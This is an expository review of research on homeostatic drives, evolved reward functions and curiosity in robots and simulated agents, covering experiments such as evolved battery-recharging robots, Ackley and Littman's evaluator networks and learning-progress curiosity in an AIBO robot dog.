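An agent can have the right set points and still overshoot them. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, though both routes relieve thirst. They conclude that an animal's reward depends on the relief that the taste of food or water predicts, rather than on the relief itself. This would let the animal learn from a meal before digesting it, but a misleading taste can then produce a misleading reward.

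Keramati and Gutkin modelled very palatable food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward. In the example above, a meal of 0.2 gives no net reward at an energy of 0.9. A taste bonus of 0.04 raises that point to 1.0, so the agent keeps eating after it should have stopped. In their simulation, agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents with the palatable food settled above it. This is a reasonable account of how overeating could happen, but the researchers added the bonus by hand.

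In Yoshida and colleagues' foraging study, the overeating was unplanned. During training, blue balls supplied only the blue nutrient. In the tests, balls of every colour contained the same mixture of red and blue nutrients. When the mixture was mostly red, robots with the ordinary metabolism took in too much of the red nutrient. The researchers think the robots ran short of the blue nutrient and, as they had learned to do, kept collecting blue balls, which now supplied mostly red.

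A person might make the same mistake with a relabelled tin, but would probably notice eventually. The researchers had switched off learning before the tests, so these robots could not correct the habits that had served their needs in training.

### How much of this is emergence?

The foraging robots learned to walk, find food and choose between foods. Their designers supplied the two nutrients, the set points, the distance measure and the sensors that distinguished red from blue. The reward was mostly homeostatic but included small penalties for leaning and for effort. A robot halfway to starvation earned 9 points for a ball of the nutrient it lacked, while leaning by half a radian subtracted about a thousandth of a point per step.

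These agents do well by the working criteria for a drive. Their choice of food varies with their internal state, and they stop seeking food when eating more would take them past the set point. They can also trade one need off against another. The designer decides how much each need counts, though. When Yoshida and colleagues made the blue nutrient count up to sixteen times as much as the red, the robots regulated the red less closely.

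The push to eat grows as energy falls mostly because the reward uses the squared gap. If D were the plain gap, a meal of 0.2 would earn a reward of 0.2 at any energy up to 0.8, and a starving agent would get no more from it than a slightly hungry one. Squaring the gap is a sensible design choice, but in animals evolution would have had to produce both that rule and the set points.

Learning makes the biggest difference in recruiting new means to a goal. The Nao could only reach for the balls in the way its program allowed, whereas the foraging robots had to discover every step of getting food. They would presumably have passed Teitelbaum's test during training. Once the researchers had switched off learning, though, the robots would have failed it, because they could not have learned to press a bar for food. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting a trained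 agent continue learning when its surroundings change.

The simulation also let a nearly starved robot walk as well as a fed one until it died. The robot therefore lacked what *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls vulnerability, where a failing body makes it harder to look after oneself.

For human-like drives, the theory's larger limitation is the range of needs it covers. Keramati and Gutkin accept that it doesn't yet explain rewards such as novelty and company, which have no obvious link to a bodily quantity. Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic in their 2025 review. They cite proposals that people treat financial goals as set points, and evidence that some brain circuits regulate social contact much as others regulate thirst. If that is right, company is a separate need with its own set point, which would fit Harlow's findings with monkeys. An engineer would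 then have to add that need to a robot, as Breazeal did with Kismet. An agent that regulates only energy and water might learn to follow whoever brings food, but it would get no reward from company alone.

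## What does selection for survival produce when nothing is rewarded?

The foraging robots learned because each useful ball earned them points. A population can adapt without any of its members earning points, as long as some variants last longer than others and copies of the survivors replace those that are lost. Suppose a large population of programs is split evenly between two kinds. At each step, 10% of the first kind and 5% of the second stop running, and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaces each program that stops. After 50 steps, the longer-lived kind makes up about 94% of the population.

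Artificial life researchers have run populations like this since the early 1990s. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs competed for a computer's memory and processor time, and copying errors introduced variation. Some programs evolved into parasites, which were short programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites survived well without anything like hunger. Larry Yaeger's Polyworld (1994) is more relevant here because its agents had vision, simple nervous systems and a metabolism.

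### Recharging without instructions

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) evolved neural networks to drive a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 mm across, around a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm. A tower of lamps stood in one corner, and the floor beneath it was black. The robot started with a full simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving over the black patch refilled it instantly. Each network received readings from eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a floor sensor and the battery. Five hidden units combined these readings with their own previous activity to set the speed of the two wheels.

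A network's connections stayed fixed while it drove the robot, so no robot learned anything during its life. Selection did use a score, which determined how many offspring each network left:

score per step = speed × (1 − strongest wall signal)

The scoring formula left out the battery, the lamps and the black patch, and the robot scored nothing while it was on the patch. Recharging helped only indirectly, by giving the robot more steps in which to score. The researchers added up the score over a robot's life and divided it by 150, the maximum number of steps. A robot that averaged 0.6 per step would finish with 0.2 if its battery ran out after 50 steps, but with nearly 0.6 if it kept recharging and spent little time on the patch.

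Floreano and Mondada tested 100 networks per generation in the robot, one at a time, for 240 generations. This took ten days, but would have taken about six years with real batteries. The best network of the last generation drove the robot across the arena at nearly full speed, returned it to the charging patch with about a tenth of its charge left, and drove it off again as soon as it had turned round. They then started the robot from four points at the same distance from the patch. It avoided the patch when its battery was full and drove straight there when it had 12% charge.

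They also recorded the hidden units and found one whose activity stayed low and steady, apart from brief changes after turns, until the battery became critically low. It then climbed until the robot reached the charger. The same unit's activity also varied with the robot's location. When the researchers set the robot down at regularly spaced points and took one reading at each, neighbouring points gave similar values, and the pattern changed with the direction the robot faced. When it faced away from the lamps, the pattern was oriented towards the charger. These stationary readings were much the same with a full battery as with a low one, so the unit's response to the battery appeared only while the robot was moving.

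This comes close to a drive that nobody programmed. An internal state rises as the charge runs out, accompanies the trip to the charger, and falls afterwards. The robot chose different routes with full and low batteries, so its choice depended on its charge. The role of the single hidden unit is less certain, because the researchers recorded its activity but didn't disable it.

Floreano and Mondada supplied the battery gauge and put a lamp over the charger, and evolution supplied the use of the gauge, including the level at which to turn back. They therefore give the robot too much credit when they describe returning to the charger as a goal it created for itself. The behavior was also fragile. When small obstacles stood in the arena from the start, the robots never evolved to return regularly. When the researchers added obstacles only after homing had evolved, the best robots could reach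 the charger from very few starting points, even after almost 1,000 hours. The robot would also have failed Teitelbaum's test, because its connections were fixed.

### Three worlds in a virtual Petri dish

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, removed the score as well. A simulated body moves around a dish containing two sources it can sense at short range, one of which contains food. A longer-range signal gives an estimate of where the food is, and a built-in command pushes the body weakly towards that estimate. A controller with only twenty adjustable numbers, far too few for planning, adds its own push.

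Each controller has a clock that runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over its body, with the same position and speed. The controller can't sense its clock. If the clock lasts 100 ticks away from food, a controller that spends 3.4% of its time near food lasts about 103 ticks, and one that spends 85.6% of its time there lasts about 535, so the second has far more chances to be copied.

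Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes and tested each condition three times with different random seeds. He measured occupancy, the share of time spent near food, over the last 20 lifetimes.

In World 1, the built-in command already brought the body close to the food. The controllers that spread added a nearly constant backward push. This kept the body below the speed at which its heading updates, so its heading froze and the push always acted in the same direction across the dish. Together, the push and the built-in command left the body just inside the food region. Shkolnikov found that a constant push that used no sensors produced the same gain. A controller he built by hand to steer by the sensors did better, so selection had produced a strategy that mutation could easily reach rather than the best one available.

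Shkolnikov first interpreted the improvement as learned steering. When that proved wrong, he designed World 2, in which the food moves while the estimate of its position goes out of date. A constant push works much less well there, and the evolved controllers came to use the local signal that gives the food's direction. Removing that signal sharply reduced their occupancy. When he kept the mutations but made the clock run at the same rate everywhere, occupancy stayed below the level the best constant push could achieve.

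World 3 tested what happens when a useful habit becomes harmful. Halfway through the run, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food signal. In a separate test, he moved the food to the other source. He compared populations that kept evolving with ones that kept their old controllers. In the main condition, the controllers also inherited their mutation size.

| Condition | Occupancy |
|---|---|
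| World 2, starting population | 0.034 |
| World 2, best constant push | 0.405 |
| World 2, hand-built steering | 0.674 |
| World 2, evolved, three seeds | 0.684, 0.740, 0.856 |
| World 3, signal swapped, frozen | below 0.01 |
| World 3, signal swapped, still evolving | above 0.405 in all three seeds |
| World 3, food moved, frozen | 0.433, 0.173, 0.198 |
| World 3, food moved, still evolving | 0.802, 0.540, 0.715 |

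After the swap, the typical controller steered in the opposite direction in response to the food signal. Populations with a fixed mutation size recovered less reliably. One version stayed near zero in all three runs, and another reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048. The 2,048 lineages in a run share the same world and random events, so each condition effectively has a sample of three. That is enough to show that recovery can happen, but not to estimate how often.

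The recovery has a precedent in physical robots. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that populations that had evolved to return to a battery charger adapted very quickly to important changes in their surroundings. In the Petri dish, too, the population adapted rather than the individual controllers. Someone watching one body would see it lose the food and find it again, but the controllers with the old habit had expired and others had replaced them. To change its own habits, a controller would need a way to judge its results, such as an inherited evaluator, which is fixed at birth and scores situations as good or bad.

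Shkolnikov calls what evolved a drive, meaning any influence that determines whether behaviour continues, stops or changes. Even in World 2, what evolved doesn't meet the stricter definition used here, because a controller whose clock has almost run out receives the same signals as a new one in the same position and so can't try harder to reach the food. Shkolnikov also says the results do not establish self-preservation by an individual controller.

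### Populations without resets

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let agents compete for food that grows back, mainly next to existing food. They ran the simulation for a million steps, without resetting it, on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. An agent loses 0.025 units of energy each step and gains 1 from each piece of food, up to a maximum energy of 3. It produces a mutated copy of itself if it keeps its energy high enough for 140 steps, and dies if it has no energy for 200 steps.

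In the run that the researchers studied most closely, some agents travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they passed, while others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread. The researchers then put 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small test worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of them were more likely to eat the food they could see when it was scarce than when it was plentiful.

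The agents' restraint may have been a response to how much food was in view, even though it looks like a controlled appetite. Hamon and colleagues varied the food around the agents, not the energy inside them. The agents' networks received no reading of that energy, only a view of the surroundings, the previous action and whether the agent had just eaten. Each network had a small memory, which could in principle have tracked the time since the last meal and so served as a measure of hunger.

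Selection can also fail before it produces anything useful. Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, when food and population had grown too fast. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben put 500 agents into a world of edible and poisonous plants. A poisonous plant took away twice as much energy as an edible one supplied. With evolution alone, the population lasted only about 1,000 steps. Agents had to be 1,000 steps old before they could mate, so there were probably few offspring for selection to act on.

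### When a reflex is enough

A drive helps a machine survive only if acting on an internal reading works better than ignoring it. In the Petri dish, being near food was always good, so a controller that could sense its clock would have gained little over one that always headed for the food. The battery reading was useful to the Khepera robot because it had to leave its charger to score and return to recharge.

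Floreano and Mondada suggest repeating their experiment without the score and breeding from the robots that live longest. This would test survival more directly, but it would probably produce simpler behavior, because the easiest way to live longest in that arena is to stay on the black patch. The researchers capped each life at 150 steps partly because a robot that stayed there would otherwise never die. Selecting only for survival would therefore remove the main reason for the robot to evolve anything like hunger.

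Needing a second resource can also force a machine to leave the first, if the two are in different places. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents with no rewards. The agents needed water and energy to live, and biomass to reproduce. In a world with a beach along the water, agents that strayed inland often failed to find their way back and died there, leaving their biomass behind. Eventually most of the biomass lay on dry land, and the population in the water shrank.

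Some populations then evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water. On the three largest map sizes, this happened in all twelve runs with a compass but only one of the twelve without. Small populations were much less secure, and on the smallest map three of the four populations with a compass died out.

Thirst would be a good solution to the two-resource problem on the beach, because an agent could go inland while it had water to spare and turn back as it ran low. The agent can sense its own water level but has no memory, so it must turn back either by chance or in response to something it senses, most obviously its water level. However, an agent that turned at random and headed towards the sea slightly more often than away from it might also get back in time. Bejjani and colleagues identify these trips from population counts and maps of remaining food, which can't distinguish the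 two explanations. An experimenter could tell them apart by fixing the agent's water reading at full as it set off inland. An agent that relied on thirst would then keep walking until it died, while one that turned at random would come back as usual.

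## Can evolution give a learning agent its own likes and dislikes?

Shkolnikov's controllers couldn't change their own habits, and Yoshida's foraging robots could do so only because their designers had decided what to reward. To learn without a designer's reward, an agent would need some other way to tell whether an action had gone well.

An agent can't learn all of its likes and dislikes. Suppose it learns that a full stomach is good because a full stomach usually comes before a rise in energy. To learn this, it must already treat a rise in energy as good. If it learned that too, it must have relied on an earlier standard, and so on. Batali and Grundy argue that at least one standard has to be innate, or the regress never ends. In animals, evolution supplied that standard as an inherited evaluator.

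Prediction is a partial exception, because an agent can check its predictions against what its sensors show next, without a separate evaluator. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes an experiment with simulated foragers that learned to predict how each movement would change the distance and direction of the nearest food. The experimenters bred from the foragers that ate the most, regardless of how well they predicted. Populations that learned to predict still improved faster and ended up better at finding food than populations that learned nothing. But predicting something accurately isn't enough for an agent to know whether to approach it or avoid it.

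### Ackley and Littman's two networks

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether an agent could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned everything the agent sensed, including its own health and energy, into a single score. Its connections never changed during the agent's life. The action network chose which way to move. The agent inherited the action network's starting connections, and learning then changed them.

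Suppose the evaluator scores the agent's situation at 0.4. The agent steps north, towards a plant, and the score rises to 0.6. Because the score rose, the agent becomes more likely to step north when it is next in that situation. If the score had dropped to 0.3, the agent would have become less likely to do so.

The procedure does not check whether the scores make sense. An agent whose evaluator gives high scores near carnivores will learn to approach them and probably die young. Agents that find enough food reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly mutated copies of both networks but nothing the parents learned. Evaluators that give high scores to useful things should therefore spread without anyone telling the agents what is useful.

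Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to last to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. They then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit.

*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) describes two effects from these very long runs. In the first, agents initially had to learn that plants were worth approaching, but their descendants gradually came to approach plants from birth. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Nolfi and Floreano explain that selection favours the change because learners do badly while they are still learning, and may learn the wrong thing if they miss some crucial experience.

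The second effect is called shielding. Once the agents' inborn behaviour was good enough, a bad evaluator did little harm, so selection no longer removed it. For example, an agent that flees carnivores from birth could have an evaluator that gives carnivores a high score. Learning might slowly weaken its urge to flee, but by then the agent may already have reproduced. Someone watching it flee would wrongly conclude that its evaluator scored carnivores low. An agent's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to its evolved likes and dislikes, especially in a population that has been adapting for a long time.

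### Running it again

The original study reported no statistical tests and left out many of its settings, including the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt it, choosing their own settings where necessary. In their version, each move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, a plant restores up to 100 units, and each collision with a wall removes a tenth of the agent's full health. They ran 4,000 trials of each strategy and stopped each trial after 2,000 steps or when the last agent died, so the results measure how long populations survived rather than individual agents' lifespans.

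| Agents | Average steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random walkers | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 92 |

The top of the table supports the original claim, since evolution and learning together did better than either alone. With this many trials, the 61-step advantage over learning alone is very unlikely to be luck, but it is an improvement of only 6%.

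At the bottom of the table, populations with evolution alone died out sooner than populations of agents that wandered at random, so evolution did nothing useful by itself in these trials. That may be because the trials were short. The Baldwin and shielding effects appeared in runs of more than three million steps, at least 1,500 times as long, so the new experiment can't confirm or refute them.

It also raises doubts about how much the evaluators mattered. The agents that only learned had inherited nothing, so their evaluators were presumably random. Their populations still lasted 109 steps longer than those with fixed random networks. One possible reason is that a fixed network that steers an agent into a wall may keep doing so until the agent dies, after about ten collisions, while almost any learning will eventually change what the agent does. Evolved evaluators could then account for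 at most the other 61 steps, and inherited habits may explain some of those.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. With learning alone, populations using these rules lasted an average of 1,149 steps, longer than populations using neural networks lasted with both learning and evolution. In this world, switching to a better type of controller improved survival more than evolving goals did.

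### When an evaluator is worth inheriting

Batali and Grundy thought the original evaluators' task was too easy because their inputs included health and energy, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. An evaluator only had to score more of each as better. Batali and Grundy's own agents sensed four binary digits that described the state of the world, with nothing to indicate which digits affected fitness.

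Populations of 60 agents evolved in three worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. In "count-flip", the world described earlier, each action flips a digit. In "mod-inc", an action adds between 0 and 3 to the state's number, and the points depend on the remainder when the new number is divided by three. In "small-world", the agent earns a point in every fourth state and loses one in the state after it, and each action moves it forward by one, two or three states. How far a given action moves the agent depends on its current state.

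The table shows results for the paper's simplest kind of learner after 200 generations. The learners visited every state 100 times during their lives. The last column shows how closely the evaluator's scores matched the points each state was worth, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| World | Points per action, no learning | Points per action, learning | Match between evaluator and points |
|---|---|---|---|
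| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | about 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | about 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | just over 0.7 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. In count-flip, evolution could build good actions directly into the agents, and agents that had to learn lost points while learning. In mod-inc, the best actions and the value of each state were both hard for a small network to represent. In small-world, the best actions were fairly hard to represent, but the values followed a simple pattern, so evolution could supply the values and each agent could learn how to reach the good states.

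The same reasoning suggests that a robot would benefit from evolved likes when a simple rule holds everywhere but the way to act on it varies. "Low charge is bad" holds in every building, for example, while the route to the charger differs. Selection across many buildings should favour robots that inherit the rule and learn the route. If every robot lived in the same small arena, as Floreano and Mondada's did, it could inherit the route too.

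The Baldwin effect also appeared in small-world. The first generation gained nothing from learning because its evaluators were random, but by the 20th generation, learning helped. In one simulation, untrained agents from the 400th generation did better than fully trained agents from the 20th.

Batali and Grundy also gave every newborn a random action network, so agents could inherit an evaluator but no habits. All the agents did worse, but in one type of learner the evaluators became more accurate. This fits with shielding, since selection favors accurate evaluators more strongly when agents have to depend on them.

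### Useful mistakes

Even the evaluators in small-world were wrong about some states, and some of these mistakes helped. Batali and Grundy examined one agent that became more likely to repeat an action if it led to a state that its evaluator scored above 0.5.

From state 12, this agent could move to state 13, which lost a point, or to states 14 and 15, which were worth nothing. An evaluator that passed only the states worth a point would have failed all three, and the agent would have had no reason to avoid 13. The evolved evaluator wrongly passed state 14, so the agent, which was born with a tendency to go from 12 to 13, learned to go to 14 instead.

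Overrating a neutral state can also be risky. From state 1, the agent could reach state 4, worth one point, or state 2, worth nothing, and its evaluator rated both favorably. The agent happened to learn to choose state 4.

Another type of agent learned to predict the state that each action would lead to, and then used its evaluator to score the predictions. Although its training always included the correct answer, it had inherited a strong bias towards predicting that the first digit would be 1. This merged the 16 states into eight pairs. Both members of each pair were worth the same number of points, so the agent had fewer states to evaluate without losing any information about points. Most of its predictions were wrong, but it usually chose reasonable actions.

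Batali and Grundy found distortions like these in every simulation. A robot with an evolved evaluator might therefore pursue things that do it no good, because pursuing them had kept its ancestors from harm. Such a robot would be rather more animal-like than one that values each thing exactly as much as it contributes to survival.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put this idea in a general form. They start with a measure of fitness, a particular learner and a set of possible reward functions. The learner lives a full life under each reward function, in a range of environments, and the best one is defined as follows:

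best reward = the reward that leads the learner to collect the most fitness, on average, over its life

One option is to reward the learner with fitness itself. No other reward could beat this if the learner had unlimited time and computing power. A real learner has limited amounts of both, so it may do better with a reward that gives it more guidance.

In the hungry-thirsty example, an agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counts only the time the agent spends not hungry, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and its thirst keeps coming back. Suppose there is a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and the food is ten steps from the water. An agent that drinks and walks straight to the food has only about a 35% chance of getting there before it is thirsty again. A beginner that wanders around will very rarely drink and then reach the food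 in time, so it learns little from a reward given only for eating.

A penalty for being thirsty gives a learning agent something to learn from much sooner. The best reward functions in the experiment treated thirst as bad, even though drinking added nothing to fitness directly. A planner would treat water as an instrumental goal and stop drinking if it found it could eat while thirsty. An agent with the thirst penalty would keep drinking, because avoiding thirst is part of what it learns to pursue.

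Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same framework to ask why people get used to good fortune and keep comparing what they have with something better. Their reward function combines the payoff, its difference from what the agent expected, and its difference from the level the agent aspires to. If all three count equally, a payoff of 5 is worth 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 to an agent that expected 4 and aspires to 8. Once the agent expects 5, the same payoff is worth only 2, a simple form of habituation.

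Agents with these comparisons learned faster and collected more in many environments, because dissatisfaction made them look for something better. They did badly when the comparisons were too strong or when there were many similar options. Dubey and colleagues call such agents less happy, but they mean that the agents' total reward was lower, which doesn't show that the agents felt anything. The researchers wrote both comparisons into the reward function themselves, and their search showed that the comparisons were useful. This is weaker evidence than if an evolving population had invented them.

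### Rewards that evolve in robots and ecosystems

In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2011), Stefan Elfwing and colleagues evolved reward functions for Cyber Rodents, small wheeled robots that search for battery packs. Each robot had a subpopulation of virtual agents that took turns controlling it and learned basic survival behaviours during their lives. Agents could reproduce only by exchanging genomes with another robot's agents, and were more likely to have offspring if they had plenty of energy at the time. Evolution also adjusted the agents' learning settings and how they chose between behaviours. The researchers did most of this in simulation and then transferred the results to two real robots.

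This experiment is more relevant to embodied AI than one in a world with 16 states, because the rewards had to be useful to a robot that could run out of energy. But the researchers decided in advance which basic behaviours the agents would learn. Searching for batteries was one of them, so evolution had to find a way to reward it but didn't have to discover the behaviour itself.

Evolved rewards may also need to change when the surroundings do. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures called Ents that eat plants, reproduce and learn from a reward function with several parts. An Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each part and an expectation of how much reward that part should bring over time. It updates both from its own experience and passes the new versions to its offspring. In the experiments, the population gave up a harmful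 behaviour that its reward function had originally encouraged, did more of the behaviours that helped it, and responded appropriately to new objects.

The Ents' likes changed in ways that helped them avoid extinction, even though nobody corrected their rewards and the reward function didn't explicitly reward survival. But animals don't inherit their mothers' revised tastes through their genes, so this is better evidence about what engineers could build than about what natural selection produces. Bailey also chose the initial parts of the reward function.

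### Likes and drives

Batali and Grundy's small-world provides the strongest evidence that evolution can produce likes nobody designed, because evolution had to discover which states were good from unlabeled inputs. But that world had only 16 states, and the same method didn't help in the other two worlds. The experiments with richer worlds gave evolution more help. Ackley and Littman's evaluators received health and energy directly, and Singh, Lewis and Barto's search only had to decide how good or bad each combination of hunger and thirst was.

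A like may also stay just as strong after the need has been met, so it isn't necessarily a drive. Ackley and Littman's evaluator had a single layer, so it could only multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and squash the total into a score. If being near a plant had a positive weight, moving towards one would raise the score whether the agent was starving or full. The evaluator could favour both plants and having energy, but it couldn't favour approaching plants only when energy was low. The hungry-thirsty agent comes closer to having a drive, because drinking removes the penalty for thirst and so removes the reason to look for water.

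An evaluator with a hidden layer could score the sight of a plant differently depending on the energy reading, which the single layer can't do. Floreano and Mondada's robot had a hidden layer and an unlabelled battery reading among its inputs, but it couldn't learn. A more direct test would evolve an evaluator with those inputs for a robot that learns, and move the charger every generation so that no robot could inherit the route. If the evolved evaluator scored the sight of the charger high when the battery was low and low when it was full, selection would have produced something much closer to hunger, without anyone deciding how much charge was enough.

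## Does staying alive make an agent curious?

Hunger has an obvious use for a machine that must keep itself running. Curiosity is harder to justify, because exploring uses energy and exposes the machine to hazards it could have avoided. A robot parked next to a reliable charger seems to have little reason to leave.

Agents that earn reward only for surviving tend to stay put. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) gave simulated agents the survival reward discussed earlier, 1 point per step alive. One agent controlled a cart with a pole balanced on it, and died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. It kept the pole nearly upright, although it would have earned just as much with the pole at 30 degrees. A four-legged robot that died if it fell over spent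 long periods going nowhere. A "mouse" that shared a grid with a cat spent much of its time near the food. It sometimes lured the cat away by running round an obstacle, clockwise 90% of the time. The mouse and the four-legged robot behaved like this even though the researchers made them take some actions at random.

The reward made the mouse cautious but not curious. The mouse had little to find out, though, because the researchers had calculated its strategy from complete knowledge of the grid. Curiosity might still help an agent survive in a world it doesn't know.

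### The dark room

Predictive processing theories of the brain face a similar puzzle. According to them, the mind's main aim is to reduce prediction error, the difference between what it predicts and what it senses. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) sets out the standard objection that a creature with this aim should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because such a room is almost perfectly predictable.

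The philosopher Colin Klein points out that it doesn't help to reply that the creature would get hungry, because hunger in a dark room is predictable too, getting steadily worse until the creature dies.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a better reply, which is that surprise depends on what the creature expects of itself:

surprise = −ln(probability of the observation, according to the creature's model)

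If a model of the room alone gives darkness a probability of 0.99, another second of darkness has a surprise of 0.01. If the model instead has the creature spending 1% of its time in dark rooms, the same second has a surprise of 4.6, and the creature can reduce it by leaving. Natural selection can supply such expectations, including an aversion to dehydration, according to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*. A bat could have different expectations and be content in the dark, as *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes.

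Sun and Firestone accept that this would make the creature leave the room, but worry that it could explain any behaviour at all. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty. The mechanism is also incomplete, because a thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error either by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier.

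Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body have high innate precision, meaning that the brain gives them a lot of weight. This is a reasonable answer for animals, but in a robot, a designer would still have to choose the predictions. A fixed prediction that the battery is 80% full does the same job as a set point of 80%.

It also explains why a creature would leave the room to eat, but that isn't curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that a creature that minimises surprise over a long period will be curious, because information gathered now can prevent surprises later. That may well explain why an animal inspects a new burrow, but it's less convincing for people who ride rollercoasters, since they seem to enjoy the surprise itself.

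### Avoiding surprise in an unstable world

An agent that really does minimise surprise can still lead a busy life if its surroundings keep changing. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with this reward:

reward = ln(probability of the new state, given the states seen so far in this episode)

The agent loses 0.7 points for a state with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 points for one with a probability of 0.01. In a quiet world, the agent could do well by sitting still. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose worlds that get less orderly unless the agent acts, such as Tetris, in which blocks pile up until they reach the top and end the game.

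After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played Tetris almost perfectly and without dying, about as well as an agent that lost a point each time it died. In other simulations it dodged fireballs and kept a humanoid robot from sliding off a cliff. The researchers also trained agents with two common forms of artificial curiosity, which reward novelty or surprise. Seeking more surprises can be fatal in an environment that already has plenty of them. In Tetris, the curious agents made more and more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them, and in the cliff simulation they made the humanoid jump off.

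One of the experiments did connect safety with exploration. Enemies chased the agent through a building, and it could escape into a safe room through doors that moved between episodes. Once fully trained to minimise surprise, the agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise at first in return for much less later. However, it found this strategy only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which is a form of built-in curiosity.

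### Rewarding progress instead of novelty

Agents that seek novelty have a problem similar to the dark room. An agent rewarded for prediction error can watch a screen of static forever, because the static never becomes predictable. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) warn in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that a robot could even keep running into a wall because it can't predict the bounce.

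They work in developmental robotics, in which machines acquire skills in stages through their own activity, as infants do. Their solution is a form of intrinsic motivation, a reward that comes from the agent's own learning or from novelty, with no outside payoff. It rewards learning progress:

reward = earlier average prediction error − recent average prediction error

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward |
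|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Watching static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball, while learning | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Pushing a ball, once mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The robot ignores the wall, where it has nothing left to learn, and the static, which it can't learn anything from. The ball is interesting only while the robot is getting better at predicting what the ball will do.

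The robot's errors have to be compared across similar situations. Otherwise, if it turned from the static to the wall, its error would fall from 0.50 to 0.01, and it would earn 0.49 points without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had the robot sort its experiences into groups as it went along and measure progress separately in each group.

The first test used a simulated robot that made sounds. Depending on the pitch, a sound's effects were easy to predict, learnable with practice, or impossible to predict. The robot began with the easy sounds, moved to the learnable ones after about 3,000 actions, and learned to predict their effects about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that chose its actions at random.

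### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, or swing a leg. It could also vary each movement, for example by biting lower or hitting harder. Its three yes-or-no sensors showed whether it could see a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It started without the information that biting works only when there is something to bite.

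About once a second, the dog chose the action from which it expected the most learning progress. The researchers describe one run in detail. At first the dog acted at random, and then it went through these stages:

1. It stopped biting and hitting, and only looked around.
2. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
3. It swung its leg without looking at the toy it could hit.
4. It looked back and forth around one toy, which moved in and out of view.
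5. It bit the toy that it could bite, and often succeeded.
6. It hit the other toy while looking at it.

The order roughly follows the number of things the dog had to control. Looking takes two settings, biting adds a third, and hitting takes the direction of the head plus the angle and strength of the swing.

Each run on the real robot took hours, so the researchers built a simulation from its recorded experience and ran that 200 times. In every run, the simulated dog went through a period of regularly biting the right toy, and in 78% of runs it also went through a period of regularly hitting the right toy. Only 34% followed the full expected sequence, in which the dog started by looking, then tried both biting and hitting without a proper target before it got them right. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this variation to the way infants differ, with some crawling before they sit.

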